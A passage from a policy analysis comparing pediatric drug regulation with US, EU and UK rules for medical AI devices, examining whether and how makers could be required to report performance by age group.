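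FDA sets a stricter rule for some radiology software through "special controls", which are binding conditions on particular types of moderate-risk device. For several types of software that detect, diagnose or prioritize disease on images, the test data must contain enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each, with confidence intervals. The regulations give examples such as groups with particular diseases or groups whose images came from different equipment, but do not mention age. A reviewer could still reasonably treat age groups as important cohorts for software that reads chest x-rays.

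This condition is the closest that binding US device law comes to requiring results by age, but it has two large gaps. The test cohorts come from the intended population, so software that reads adults' scans need not be tested on children. The condition also does not cover general image-processing software, which includes many tools that outline organs. Outlining tools produced some of the worst results in infants. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that 268 of 723 radiology devices had the two main product codes for image processing.

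### FDA's guidance on AI software and its updates

FDA guidance describes what the agency expects, but companies can meet the law in other ways. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which FDA published in January 2025, recommends that test data represent the intended patients and that makers report performance both overall and for subgroups, such as age groups. It includes an example model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well it performed.

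The document is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation" and will represent the agency's current thinking only when finalized. A final version would bring FDA much closer to evaluating software by age group, but a maker of software for adults could satisfy it by reporting results for ages 18 to 40, 41 to 65 and over 65.

FDA has finalized its guidance on updates to AI devices. A maker normally needs a new authorization before it changes a device significantly, which is awkward for software that improves with more data. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker and FDA agree in advance on which changes are allowed, how the maker will test them and what results they must achieve. The first of these plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to a law firm's alert, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative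 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The guidance on these plans lists age among the characteristics in which the data should match the intended patients. Whether the plan also sets a separate pass mark for each age group matters a great deal. If a test set contains 960 adults and 40 children with a disease, a model could miss the disease in every child and still detect 96% of cases.

| | Before the update | After the update |
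|---|---|---|
| Adults detected | 912 of 960 (95%) | 931 of 960 (97%) |
| Children detected | 32 of 40 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All patients detected | 944 of 1,000 (94.4%) | 951 of 1,000 (95.1%) |

If the plan requires only that overall sensitivity not fall, this update passes and goes to hospitals without a new FDA review. A separate minimum sensitivity for children would stop it.

Zapotoczny and colleagues suggest using change plans to extend a device's labeling to children as evidence accumulates after launch. FDA would first have to accept that a plan can cover adding an age group.

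### The discussion paper on generative AI

The rules for generative AI devices are even less settled. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency says it does not propose any policy change. Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that FDA had received hundreds of comments. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

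The paper sorts each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A cardiovascular risk score that leaves the decision to the user ranks lower than software that starts treatment for a stroke by itself. Functions for patients may rank higher than those for doctors because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that answers a parent's questions about a feverish baby.

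Makers would then test the device in two stages. The first, benchmarking, uses large sets of standard test cases. The second, clinical confirmation, checks the device in realistic use, for example by running it in a hospital while hiding its outputs from the staff who treat the patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy for device makers, lists ten elements of benchmarking. Children do not appear by name in that list, but at least three of the elements bear on them:

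- Clinical knowledge includes care for "special populations".
- Quantitative analysis includes calculating doses by weight.
- Subgroup performance covers demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy.

A maker could follow all three without reporting a result for infants. "Special populations" could mean pregnant women or patients with kidney disease, and a test of weight-based dosing could use adults of different sizes.

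According to the law firm WSGR, the maker would have to test the finished device, including its instructions and safeguards, and not just the underlying language model. A high score for that model on pediatric exam questions would therefore probably not be enough. The model's developer could also voluntarily give FDA a confidential file, which might include its benchmark results by subgroup.

FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Of the proposals, this one could affect children most. Innolitics strongly favors it, arguing that monitoring catches failures that no test before launch could predict and that expensive early studies can bankrupt companies. But monitoring might not reveal errors in a small group such as children.

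Suppose clinicians check 500 outputs every three months and children account for 4% of the patients, so about 20 of those outputs concern children. If the device is wrong about one child in ten, there is a 12% chance that the sample contains no such error, and even the expected two errors would be hard to notice among 500 outputs. The sample would have to deliberately include extra children. Deferred drug studies also showed that pediatric evidence is hard to get from a company once its product is on sale.

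A device that such a policy would cover may already exist. Innolitics describes the UpDoc system, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as combining a language model that handles conversation with a fixed protocol that makes the decisions. Whether the list of authorized devices includes any generative AI devices therefore depends on whether such a hybrid counts as one.

### Age discrimination and hospital software

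Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, including nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from AI software to paper flowcharts.

Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the decision did not affect the duties concerning age.

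The duty to identify tools can miss those that fail in children because they ignore age. An emergency triage model that uses the patient's age falls under the duty, but an x-ray reader that receives only the image does not, even though it can raise false alarms in infants because it takes no account of age. The general ban still applies to the x-ray reader, but a family would have to show that its poor accuracy in children amounts to unlawful discrimination, and US law permits many distinctions by age in medicine.

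When the government issued the rule, it said it would consider whether a hospital had used a tool as its developer intended, so a hospital that ran adult software on toddlers would be in a weaker position than one that followed the labeling. But the rule does not require anyone to measure performance by age, and a hospital could reduce its legal risk by not using the tool on children.

The second rule, HTI-1, requires certified health-record software to show users "source attributes", or facts about the decision tools that come with it. These include the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, descriptions of the training and test data, and any use of specific demographic data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule counts date of birth as demographic data. A pediatrician could therefore look up a tool that predicts sepsis and learn that its developer trained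 it only on adults.

Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software. The rule therefore has a wide reach, although its full duties apply only to tools that the record software's developer supplies. If a hospital adds a tool from elsewhere, the record software must have a place for the same information, but the software's developer does not have to fill it in.

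Developers also do not have to produce new evidence. If nobody has validated a tool on outside patients, the developer may state that this information is not available. This statement helps a doctor little more than the old disclaimer on drug labels did.

Even this disclosure requirement may be removed. To reduce costs for developers and health care providers, the federal office that wrote the rule has proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria in its certification program and revising seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements for AI, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The change was still a proposal in August 2026.

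### Tools that FDA does not review

FDA does not review some decision tools. A 2016 law excludes software from the definition of a device if it gives recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the reasons for them. The exclusion does not cover software that analyzes medical images. A program that suggests antibiotics from a child's records and shows the guideline behind each suggestion might qualify, and its developer would then not have to give FDA evidence for any age group.

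It is less clear how the rules apply to models that hospitals build for their own patients. Because the hospital does not sell the model, there may be no application and no public summary. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, addressed these models in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argued that Congress should create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He wants these systems regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

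The proposal matters for pediatrics because children's hospitals hold scans and records that public collections lack, including the records behind the TEDDY model. If every hospital model needed a commercial application, some of the institutions best able to build tools for children might give up. With no rules, one could build a model from its teenagers' records and use it on newborns without telling anyone outside the hospital.

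### What European device law requires

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the evidence a maker needs depends on what it claims for the device. The instructions must specify the intended patients, and the maker must have enough clinical evidence to show that the device works safely for that purpose. An independent organization, called a notified body, checks the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices. Most software that supports diagnosis needs this check.

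A company that wants to sell a fracture detector for patients aged two and over must specify that age range in its plan for evaluating the device. Evidence from adults alone would clearly be incomplete, but the company could cover children with a new study, published research or data from an equivalent device.

For that last option, the regulation treats two devices as clinically equivalent only if doctors use them in a similar population, "including as regards age, anatomy and physiology". So a company cannot easily use adult data from another device to support a claim about toddlers. The US test of substantial equivalence contains no such wording.

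The regulation still leaves much for notified bodies to decide. It does not specify how many children a study needs or require separate results for infants and teenagers. It also does not require makers to cover children at all. Lunit, for example, could lawfully offer its chest x-ray software for adults only, although children also get pneumonia.

European law allows a hospital to make and use its own device if the device meets the basic safety requirements and the hospital can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets the needs of its target patients. Because so few products cover young children, a children's hospital could often make that case.

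### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats a medical AI system as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to check it. Developers of such systems will have several duties that bear on age:

| Provision | Duty | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 | Applies "in view of its intended purpose" |
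| Article 10, data | Use training and test data that suit the people on whom the system will be used | Data need only be "sufficiently representative" |
| Article 13, instructions | Report performance for specific groups of intended patients | Only "when appropriate" |
| Annex IV, technical file | Record the system's accuracy for specific groups of intended patients | Regulators see the file, but doctors generally do not |

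Article 9 is the only one of these provisions that mentions children, but it requires the least evidence, because a developer can consider the risk to children without testing the system on any. Articles 10 and 13 come much closer to requiring evaluation by age group. If a system is meant for all ages, its developer will find it hard to defend a dataset without infants, or instructions that give only one overall accuracy figure. But the developer of a system for adults could comply fully with data from adults.

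Unlike device law, the Act places a direct duty on hospitals. Article 26 requires users of high-risk systems to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions. Developers must also assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A developer of chest x-ray software can easily foresee that a general hospital will x-ray children, so it might have to add a warning or make the software reject images of young patients.

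None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to postpone them to August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these articles would not apply directly, so the strongest European rules on results by group may change before any maker of medical AI has to follow them.

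### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still relies mainly on regulations from 2002, based on older EU device law. Makers need clinical data for the use they claim, but the regulations do not separately require results in children. Many devices with European certification can also be sold there.

British equality law does not fill the gap as section 1557 might, because the Equality Act 2010 bans age discrimination in services only for people aged 18 and over. The rules for generative AI are also changing. In October 2026, US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to it, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

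### An adult x-ray reader and a two-year-old

Suppose a hospital buys software to check chest x-rays for pneumonia and collapsed lungs. The maker tested it on adults and labeled it for patients aged 18 and over. If an emergency doctor runs it on a two-year-old's x-ray, that use is off-label. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the Label* (2026) describes AI devices as the fastest-growing form of such use in pediatrics.

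The table shows what each set of rules would have required and how much would have changed if the maker had labeled the same software for all ages. It assumes the US maker used 510(k).

| Rules | Labeled for adults | Labeled for all ages |
|---|---|---|
| Section 515A | Nothing | Nothing |
| FDA's special controls | Enough adults in each important cohort | Enough children too, if FDA treats age as an important cohort |
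| FDA's draft guidance (not binding) | Results by age among adults | Results by age, including children |
| Section 1557 | No discrimination by the hospital, but no duty to identify a tool that does not use age | The same |
| HTI-1 | Nothing, if the hospital bought the software separately | The same |
| EU device law | Clinical evidence for adults, and instructions that name them | Clinical evidence for children as well |
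| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Maker assesses foreseeable misuse, and hospital ensures that staff follow the instructions | Maker uses data that represent children and, when appropriate, reports accuracy for them |
| British device law | Clinical data for adults | Clinical data for the wider use |

If the software is labeled for adults, only the AI Act would directly require the hospital to stop the doctor from using it on a young child. In the United States, the FDA does not regulate a doctor's decision to use an authorized device off-label. The doctor would probably have no pediatric results to consult, even though adult software of this kind often misreads x-rays of children that young.

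## Where does the comparison with drugs hold, and where does it fail?

A doctor who runs software made for adults on a toddler's x-ray has much the same problem as a pediatrician who prescribed drugs made for adults in the 1980s. In both cases, the product is on the market and the child is ill, but there may be no published results in children. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* compares the neglect of age in medical AI to the earlier history of drugs and devices. According to Boston Children's Hospital, Florence Bourgeois, who worked on Brewster and colleagues' count of AI devices, also sees a parallel with drugs in companies' reasons for leaving children out.

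From there it is a short step to proposing a law like PREA for software. Spelled out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Companies develop products for adults first.
2. Children are too small a market for companies to study them later of their own accord.
3. Doctors use the products on children anyway, and this use produces little evidence.
4. Results in adults are a poor guide to results in children.
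5. Testing a product on children is worth the risk and the expense.
6. A law can make companies do the testing.

If all six are true of medical AI, regulators should require results in children before a system goes into use.

### Adult-first development, small markets and off-label use

Developers of medical AI, like drug developers, start with adults. Almost all the registered trials of FDA-authorized AI devices that Lunde reviewed excluded children. Regulatory Focus (2024) cites an estimate that drug labels first include pediatric information 7 to 10 years after approval for adults. Pediatric devices of all kinds lag adult ones by 5 to 10 years, according to MD+DI's account of an FDA workshop. Most AI devices are too new for a similar estimate.

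But the reason for starting with adults is much weaker for software. Drug companies test in adults first partly to avoid giving children drugs that turn out to be useless or poisonous. A developer can test a model on children's stored x-rays at the same time as on adults', and no child is worse off if the model fails the test.

The market for children's products is small in both industries, as Bourgeois points out. AI companies also have less money to spare than large drug companies. In the count by Zapotoczny and colleagues, 228 of 372 companies had only one AI device on the market, so they had no sales from other AI devices to fund a pediatric study. Lunde adds that investors value AI startups largely on regulatory clearance, and that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit. A company therefore earns little from further evidence about patients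 of any age. AI companies do, however, avoid the expense of developing a separate formulation for young children, such as a liquid.

Off-label use is common for devices in general. FDA reports that nearly 90% of the devices doctors use for cardiac catheterization in children are not approved for children. No comparable figure seems to exist for AI.

Doctors may find an AI error harder to notice than a drug reaction. Babies poisoned by chloramphenicol turned grey, but when AI misses a nodule, the result looks the same as it would for a clean scan. Bourgeois expects that measuring harm from these devices will require new methods. But software can save the image, its output and the child's age every time it runs. A hospital that kept these records and later added the final diagnoses could learn from routine use how well the tool works in children. So if off-label use of AI produces little evidence,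 it is mainly because hospitals don't collect it. Children would still be exposed to the tool's errors while hospitals collected this evidence, which is a good reason to test the tool on old records first.

### How drug regulators decide that adult results are good enough

How well adult results apply to children varies by drug, so regulators need a way to decide when extrapolation from adults is sound. The current international standard is EMA's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024), developed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common technical rules. It took effect in the EU in January 2025, and the US FDA announced it as final guidance in a notice, *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024).

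A company begins by comparing adults and children in three respects:

- the disease, including its causes, its course and how doctors define it
- the drug's pharmacology, or how the body absorbs and clears the drug and how the drug acts on it
- the response to treatment

Earlier practice often treated similarity between adults and children as a yes-or-no question, but E11A treats it as a matter of degree. Similarity can also vary between forms of the same disease. Many causes of heart failure in adults are unlike those in children, but dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar in both. A company could therefore use adult results only for children with that form. Similarity can also depend on the child's age. If babies lack the receptor a drug acts on for their first six months, they will not respond to the drug during that time, even if older patients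 do.

The company then lists what it still does not know and plans studies to find out. If a lot is uncertain, it may need a randomized trial in children. If the disease and the response to the drug are clearly similar in children and adults, as with many infections, it can use exposure matching, finding the dose that gives children the same blood concentration of the drug as adults.

For example, suppose a drug works in 70 kg adults at an average concentration of 10 mg per liter. The average concentration equals the rate of dosing divided by clearance, the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour. If adults clear 5 liters an hour, they need 50 mg an hour, or 1,200 mg a day. Clearance usually rises more slowly than weight, roughly with weight to the power 0.75. A child of 17.5 kg, a quarter of the adult's weight, would therefore clear

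5 × 0.25^0.75 = 1.77 liters an hour.

The child needs about 424 mg a day to reach the same concentration, so a quarter of the adult dose, 300 mg, would be too little. The company checks this prediction by measuring concentrations in a modest number of children. If the prediction is right, the company does not need to prove again that the drug works. Doses for infants need a further correction because their organs are immature.

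The guideline also warns that if a company pools data from adults and children without including enough children, the adults will dominate the estimates and real differences may go unnoticed. An overall accuracy figure for an AI tool across all ages has the same flaw.

FDA's version for devices is *Leveraging Existing Clinical Data for Extrapolation to Pediatric Uses of Medical Devices* (2016). Reviewers check that the disease occurs in children and that the adult studies measured something relevant to them. They then look for differences between the groups that could affect the device, and judge the quality of the adult data. If they expect no differences and the data are good, adult results can fully replace pediatric ones. If the differences are small and a statistical model can account for them, the company combines adult results with some from children. For example, FDA suggests that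 adult studies of devices that make openings in brain arteries could inform their use from age 13, because the brain's blood vessels are similar to adults' by then.

This guidance does not cover 510(k)s, the route to market for nearly all medical AI. Medtech Insight's *FDA Declines To Add 510(k)s To Pediatric Data Guidance* reports that device makers asked FDA to include them and it declined. FDA reasoned that a 510(k) must show equivalence to an earlier device, whereas the 2007 law on extrapolation concerns evidence that a device is effective. So most AI developers have no FDA method for deciding when adult results are good enough for children.

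### What "similar enough" would mean for a model

The three comparisons in E11A can be adapted to software. The disease question stays the same. Instead of pharmacology, a developer would compare the model's inputs, such as body proportions and image quality. Instead of comparing the response to treatment, the developer would ask whether a given score means the same thing in a child as in an adult.

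The table applies these questions to the coeliac disease model, which transferred fairly well to children, and to the models for detecting an enlarged heart, which did not.

| Question | Coeliac disease on biopsies | Enlarged heart on x-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Do doctors define the disease in the same way? | Largely, since pathologists look for the same damage to the intestine | No, because a higher ratio of heart to chest is normal in young children |
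| Does the model receive similar images? | Mostly, although some of the children's biopsies came from a different scanner | No, the proportions differ and the contrast is often lower |
| Does the same score mean the same thing? | Nearly, but the model missed more affected children at its operating point | No, false alarms became more common as age fell |

A developer using the first two rows would have started in the right direction before any test in children. Differences in how doctors define the disease are among the first things companies should check under E11A, and that check alone would have ruled out extrapolation for the heart models. This conclusion is easier to reach now that the results are known, and two examples cannot show that the method works in general.

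The last row required tests in children. *Machine Learning Achieves Pathologist-Level Coeliac Disease Diagnosis* reported that an earlier version of the coeliac model performed equally well in men and women of all ages over 19, so it was reasonable to expect the same in children. When Jaeckle and colleagues tested the newer model, it still ranked children well but lost sensitivity. The model had been a strong candidate for extrapolation, yet this weakness could only be found by testing it on children's biopsies.

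Software also has no obvious equivalent of exposure matching. That method works because the drug's concentration in the blood links the dose to the effect, so a company can measure the concentration and infer the effect. A developer could try to make children's images resemble adults', but when Erdman's group matched the contrast of the x-rays, the false alarms remained. A developer has to test a model on children's data to find out how it performs in children.

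Testing medical software in children is usually far easier than running a drug trial. Drug regulators extrapolate from adults largely to spare children unnecessary trials, but a test on stored records already spares them. For software, similarity to adults is therefore a better guide to how much testing each age group needs than to whether children need testing at all. E11A strongly recommends including adolescents in adult trials when the disease, the drug's pharmacology and the response are similar enough. Similarly, software that outlines the lungs might need only a small test in teenagers but a much larger one in infants.

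### Testing on stored records

A drug trial exposes children to a substance that may harm them, but if a model misreads an old x-ray in a test, nothing happens to the child. This difference strengthens the case for requiring tests by age group before deployment more than any other, because the main objection to pediatric drug trials doesn't apply to such tests.

The remaining question is privacy and consent. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of health records, as Slokenberga explains in *EU Regulatory Responses to Medical Machine Learning in Pediatric Care*. Developers need a legal ground, such as consent or the public interest, and the GDPR has special provisions for scientific research. It doesn't cover anonymous data, but Slokenberga warns that anonymity can be an illusion.

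Even a developer with a legal ground has no right to the records. National law decides who can obtain them. This is a particular problem in pediatrics because one country may have too few infants with a given disease, so developers often need records from several countries, each with its own rules.

Families may also object to a lawful use. Slokenberga recalls reports that the Italian government was to give IBM detailed medical records of 61 million citizens. The plan drew criticism because the patients had not consented. Parents would consent on behalf of their children, who may disagree with the decision years later.

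Testing raises fewer of these problems than training does. A hospital can run the finished software on its own computers without sharing any child's images, and send the developer only the totals, such as the number of fractures found in each age group.

Researchers can use stored records to check whether a model's output was correct, but not whether doctors would have acted on it or whether the child would have recovered sooner. To learn that, they have to study the tool in use, which brings back the usual concerns about research on children.

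### Correcting a model after release

A developer can change a medical AI model by moving its operating point or retraining it. Moving the operating point is much like changing a drug's dose, and regulators changed the pediatric doses of several drugs after studies in children. Retraining has no counterpart in drugs, because a company cannot change a molecule after approval without making a new drug.

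Makers sometimes improve their products. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* examined 69 US-authorized tools for detecting, diagnosing or prioritizing disease. By June 2022, the makers of eight products had resubmitted them with improvements. That count excludes changes too small to need a new authorization.

Because developers can correct a model, there is less reason to keep it off the market until it works at every age. A developer could label a tool for adults only and add children after retraining. But the case for measuring performance in children is just as strong, because developers cannot correct an error they don't know about. Early results are also more useful for software than for drugs. If a trial shows that a drug fails in infants, the company can do little except warn doctors, whereas a developer who learns the same about a model may be able to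 fix it before any infant depends on it.

### Results that change with the hospital and the version

A drug contains the same molecule wherever a patient takes it, but a model's performance also depends on the scanner, how staff take the images, the mix of patients and the software version. Lunde cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

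Testing more patients from the same hospital does not solve this problem. If a model detects 85% of 1,000 sick children at one hospital, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. But that margin accounts for chance in which of that hospital's patients were tested, and the model could still detect only 70% of sick children at a hospital with older equipment.

Updates cause a similar problem. Lunde notes that software may change so quickly that the version in a trial is obsolete by the time the trial ends.

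Both points weaken the case for a rule that relies on a single test before deployment, because passing it would establish less than a successful drug trial does. The test is still worth running, since a model that fails in infants at the first hospital is unlikely to be safe to use on them at the next. Repeating it also takes little work once someone has assembled the records. A developer can run each new version on the same 1,000 children's x-rays overnight, while a drug company would have to recruit 1,000 more children.

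### Weak evidence in adults

Extrapolation depends on good adult evidence, which drugs usually have. US law requires substantial evidence that a new drug works, normally from large randomized trials. Lunde looked for comparable evidence on the 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Just three (0.2%) had a trial that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or hospital readmission.

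| Specialty | Devices linked to a registered trial | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 6 of 62 | 9.7% |
| Cardiovascular | 12 of 126 | 9.5% |
| Radiology | 3 of 1,059 | 0.3% |
| Anesthesiology | 0 of 22 | 0% |
| All others | 13 of 88 | 14.8% |

Radiology has the most devices but almost the lowest share tested in trials, and researchers have found most of the failures in children there. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Nine trials reported results for any subgroup, and only four of those split the results by age.

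There is probably somewhat more evidence than these figures suggest. The review found trials through links in FDA's public summaries, so it missed any trial that a summary left out. It also did not look at devices without AI, which may have few trials as well. However, it classed four of the 34 trials as retrospective, meaning that they used past records. Zapotoczny and colleagues found a similar share on an earlier version of FDA's list, where 27 of 952 entries had registered trials.

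A device without a registered trial may still have been tested in other ways. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports a formal trial for 8.6% of applications, an analysis of past patients for 68.6% and no clinical testing for 22.8%. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found only six randomized trials among 691 devices. The summaries for 305 devices described how the maker collected its data, and for 252 of those the maker used only past records. Among the studies whose size was given in the summary, the median was 300 patients.

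This weakens the case for requiring trials that show children benefit, because regulators would be asking for proof that they rarely ask for in adults. But it strengthens the case for requiring developers to measure accuracy in children. Many already measure it in adults from past records, so a rule would extend a common practice to more patients. Developers also have less to extrapolate from when the adult evidence is thin.

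The comparison is also weaker because a drug acts on the child's body, while most medical AI acts through a doctor. A wrong output does no harm if the radiologist ignores it, and the studies of imaging tools in children did not measure harm. Chloramphenicol had killed babies before doctors lowered the dose, and there is no comparable record for AI. Still, hospitals buy these tools because they expect doctors to rely on them. A radiologist who has seen the software be right about hundreds of adults may not know to distrust it when the patient is two years old. The difference is a reason to demand less evidence for tools whose work doctors routinely check than for tools that act without a doctor, but it does not make adult results informative about infants in either case.

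### No exclusivity to extend

Most software has no exclusivity period that a reward like BPCA's could extend. A rival can write its own program to find fractures and, under the 510(k) route, can even cite the first company's device as the one its program resembles. Similarly, in Europe, makers of drugs for rare diseases receive market exclusivity, while makers of devices for those diseases have no parallel incentive, according to *Orphan medical devices*. Congress could not simply copy BPCA for AI, though it could pay companies for pediatric studies in some other way.

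This weakens the case for a rule that offers makers nothing in return. Three specialists in pediatric devices, writing for Baylor College of Medicine, want makers to state whether a device is for children and whether they tested it on any. But they warn that if the statement is compulsory and pediatric testing remains expensive, the rational choice is to print "not indicated for pediatric use" and skip the testing. Companies that now leave children out without saying so would then exclude them explicitly. The writers want any such rule paired with support, including simpler validation and incentives like those for rare-disease drugs. They lead a consortium that helps device developers, so they know the costs well but also have an interest in more support.

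They accept most of the comparison with drugs, and their warning adds a lesson from it, because the response they predict is much like drug companies' response to the 1979 labeling rule. Slokenberga makes a related complaint about Europe. Writing while the AI Act was still a proposal, she found that the EU's rules on data, devices and AI set standards for pediatric tools but, unlike its law on children's medicines, did not directly encourage anyone to make them. She feared that developers would therefore give children low priority.

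The best answer to the Baylor group is that the escape they describe exists only because device law requires evidence just for the patients a maker says its device is for. Apart from its waivers and exemptions, PREA applies even to a company that seeks approval only for adults. A similar rule for AI would cover a chest x-ray reader labeled only for adults. Its developer would also need less compensation than a drug company, since running finished software on stored x-rays should cost far less than the €18.9 million spent on research for the average European plan for a drug. For developers who cannot afford even a small study, the drug record offers only one model that does not depend on exclusivity, the public funding of studies of off-patent drugs.

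## What form could a requirement take, and what could go wrong?

A rule on results by age could ask for as little as one line on a label or as much as a new test in every hospital. Most proposals fit one of five designs:

- **Disclosure.** The maker states the ages of the patients it tested.
- **Label limit.** The maker may offer the product only for the ages it tested.
- **Duty to test.** The maker must test the product in children or justify not doing so, with waivers and deferrals.
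- **Deadline.** The maker may sell first but must monitor the product and report children's results by a set date.
- **Hospital testing.** Each hospital tests the product on its own patients.

To compare them, imagine a lung nodule detector that performs like MONAI, the research tool that found 95.5% of nodules in adults but only 53.1% in patients aged 4 to 17. The maker has tested it on 800 adults and no children, so nobody yet knows that it finds fewer nodules in children. A general hospital wants to buy it. A doctor there is treating a nine-year-old with bone cancer, whose CT scan may show whether the cancer has reached the lungs.

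| Design | The maker | The hospital | The child's doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Prints "tested in 800 adults and no children" | Sees the gap before buying | Knows that the detector is untested in children, but not how often it fails |
| Label limit | Labels the detector for ages 18 and over | Blocks it from children's scans or accepts off-label use | Relies on the radiologist alone or uses the detector off-label |
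| Duty to test | Runs it on stored scans of children and publishes the 53% | Keeps it off children's scans until a better version arrives | Knows that a clear result means little |
| Deadline | Sells it now and reports children's results within two years | Uses it on children and collects the results | May have no figure for two years |
| Hospital testing | Lends the software for a trial | Runs it on its own stored scans of children | Asks the radiology department for the local figure |

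### Where each design could fail

Disclosure is the easiest requirement to meet, since a maker already knows whom it tested. The American College of Radiology (ACR) wants standard wording on every device. In *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources*, ACR's pediatric AI group asks for the ages of the people tested, the ages for which the device is suitable, and a warning if FDA has not cleared it for children. Zapotoczny and colleagues want FDA to record ages as numbers in a database, so that a hospital could search for every device that covers a two-year-old. They also want FDA's drug and device centers to agree on who counts as a child.

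An age range can mislead even when it is accurate. A maker that tested 799 adults and one four-year-old could truthfully print "tested in patients aged 4 to 90". The label should therefore give the number of patients in each age band and how many of them had the disease. Even then, readers would not learn that the detector misses almost half of children's nodules, because nobody would have measured its accuracy in children.

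Under a label limit, the makers of the 102 devices that Zapotoczny and colleagues found labeled for all ages would have to produce children's results or drop the claim. The limit would do less for the nine-year-old, because doctors may use devices off-label. A general hospital might also run the detector on children by accident if its scanner sends every chest CT to the software.

The limit could even harm children whose scans the software never reads. ACR's group asks hospitals that treat both adults and children to consider the effect on children before using a tool only in adults. If the detector moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list, adults with possible nodules move up and the nine-year-old's scan moves down.

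Of the five designs, only a duty to test would make the maker find the 53% before selling the detector. Marla Sammer of Texas Children's Hospital and colleagues in Cincinnati have asked Congress for a law on imaging AI similar to the drug laws of 2002 and 2003, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists want ‘immediate’ action to ensure AI is safe, effective*. If that law worked like PREA, the maker could not escape it by labeling the detector for adults.

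It could still ask for a waiver. Drug companies had requested 2,443 waivers by the end of 2024, and FDA had granted 2,060 of them, according to FDA's *CDER Pediatric Waivers*. FDA granted 1,669 because the studies were impossible or highly impracticable, and only 184 because there was strong evidence that the drug would be unsafe, ineffective or both. Many of the waivers were surely reasonable, because a waiver can cover a single age group and some diseases hardly occur in newborns, for example.

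The nodule detector's maker could make a good case for a waiver for newborns, but it could not credibly claim that testing in schoolchildren is impracticable, because children's hospitals already hold CT scans of children with cancer. A law for software would therefore need to define "impracticable" more narrowly than the drug law does, at least when a test needs only stored records.

Companies have often missed deadlines for pediatric studies. For seven of the new drugs that FDA approved in 1991, companies promised to do pediatric studies after approval. Only one of the seven had gained pediatric labeling when FDA issued *Regulations Requiring Manufacturers to Assess the Safety and Effectiveness of New Drugs* (1998). Legal deadlines helped, but estimates of how much differ. According to FDA's *Pediatric Study Progress*, 822 deferred drug studies had reached their due dates by the end of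 2024, and companies had completed 481 (59%) by those dates. McGonigle and colleagues found that only 24% of the studies they examined were on time. They counted only new drugs and used the original deadlines, whereas FDA counts a study with an extension as on time if it meets the new date. These differences may explain much of the gap.

Software would allow a better penalty for missed deadlines than drugs do. Withdrawing a drug would take it away from adults too, but a maker can turn a detector off only for patients under 18. Permission to use the detector in children could lapse automatically if the maker missed the deadline. Several radiology societies make a similar proposal in a joint statement, *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, which recommends periodic license renewals for AI tools.

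Monitoring also works only if someone notices the errors. ACR runs a registry, Assess-AI, that collects AI results, anonymized patient details and information from radiologists' reports, so that a hospital can compare its figures with national ones. ACR (2026) lists collapsed lungs and bone age among the registry's uses, but not lung nodules. Radiologists' reports are an imperfect check, because if the detector and the radiologist both miss a nodule, the registry will record that they agreed.

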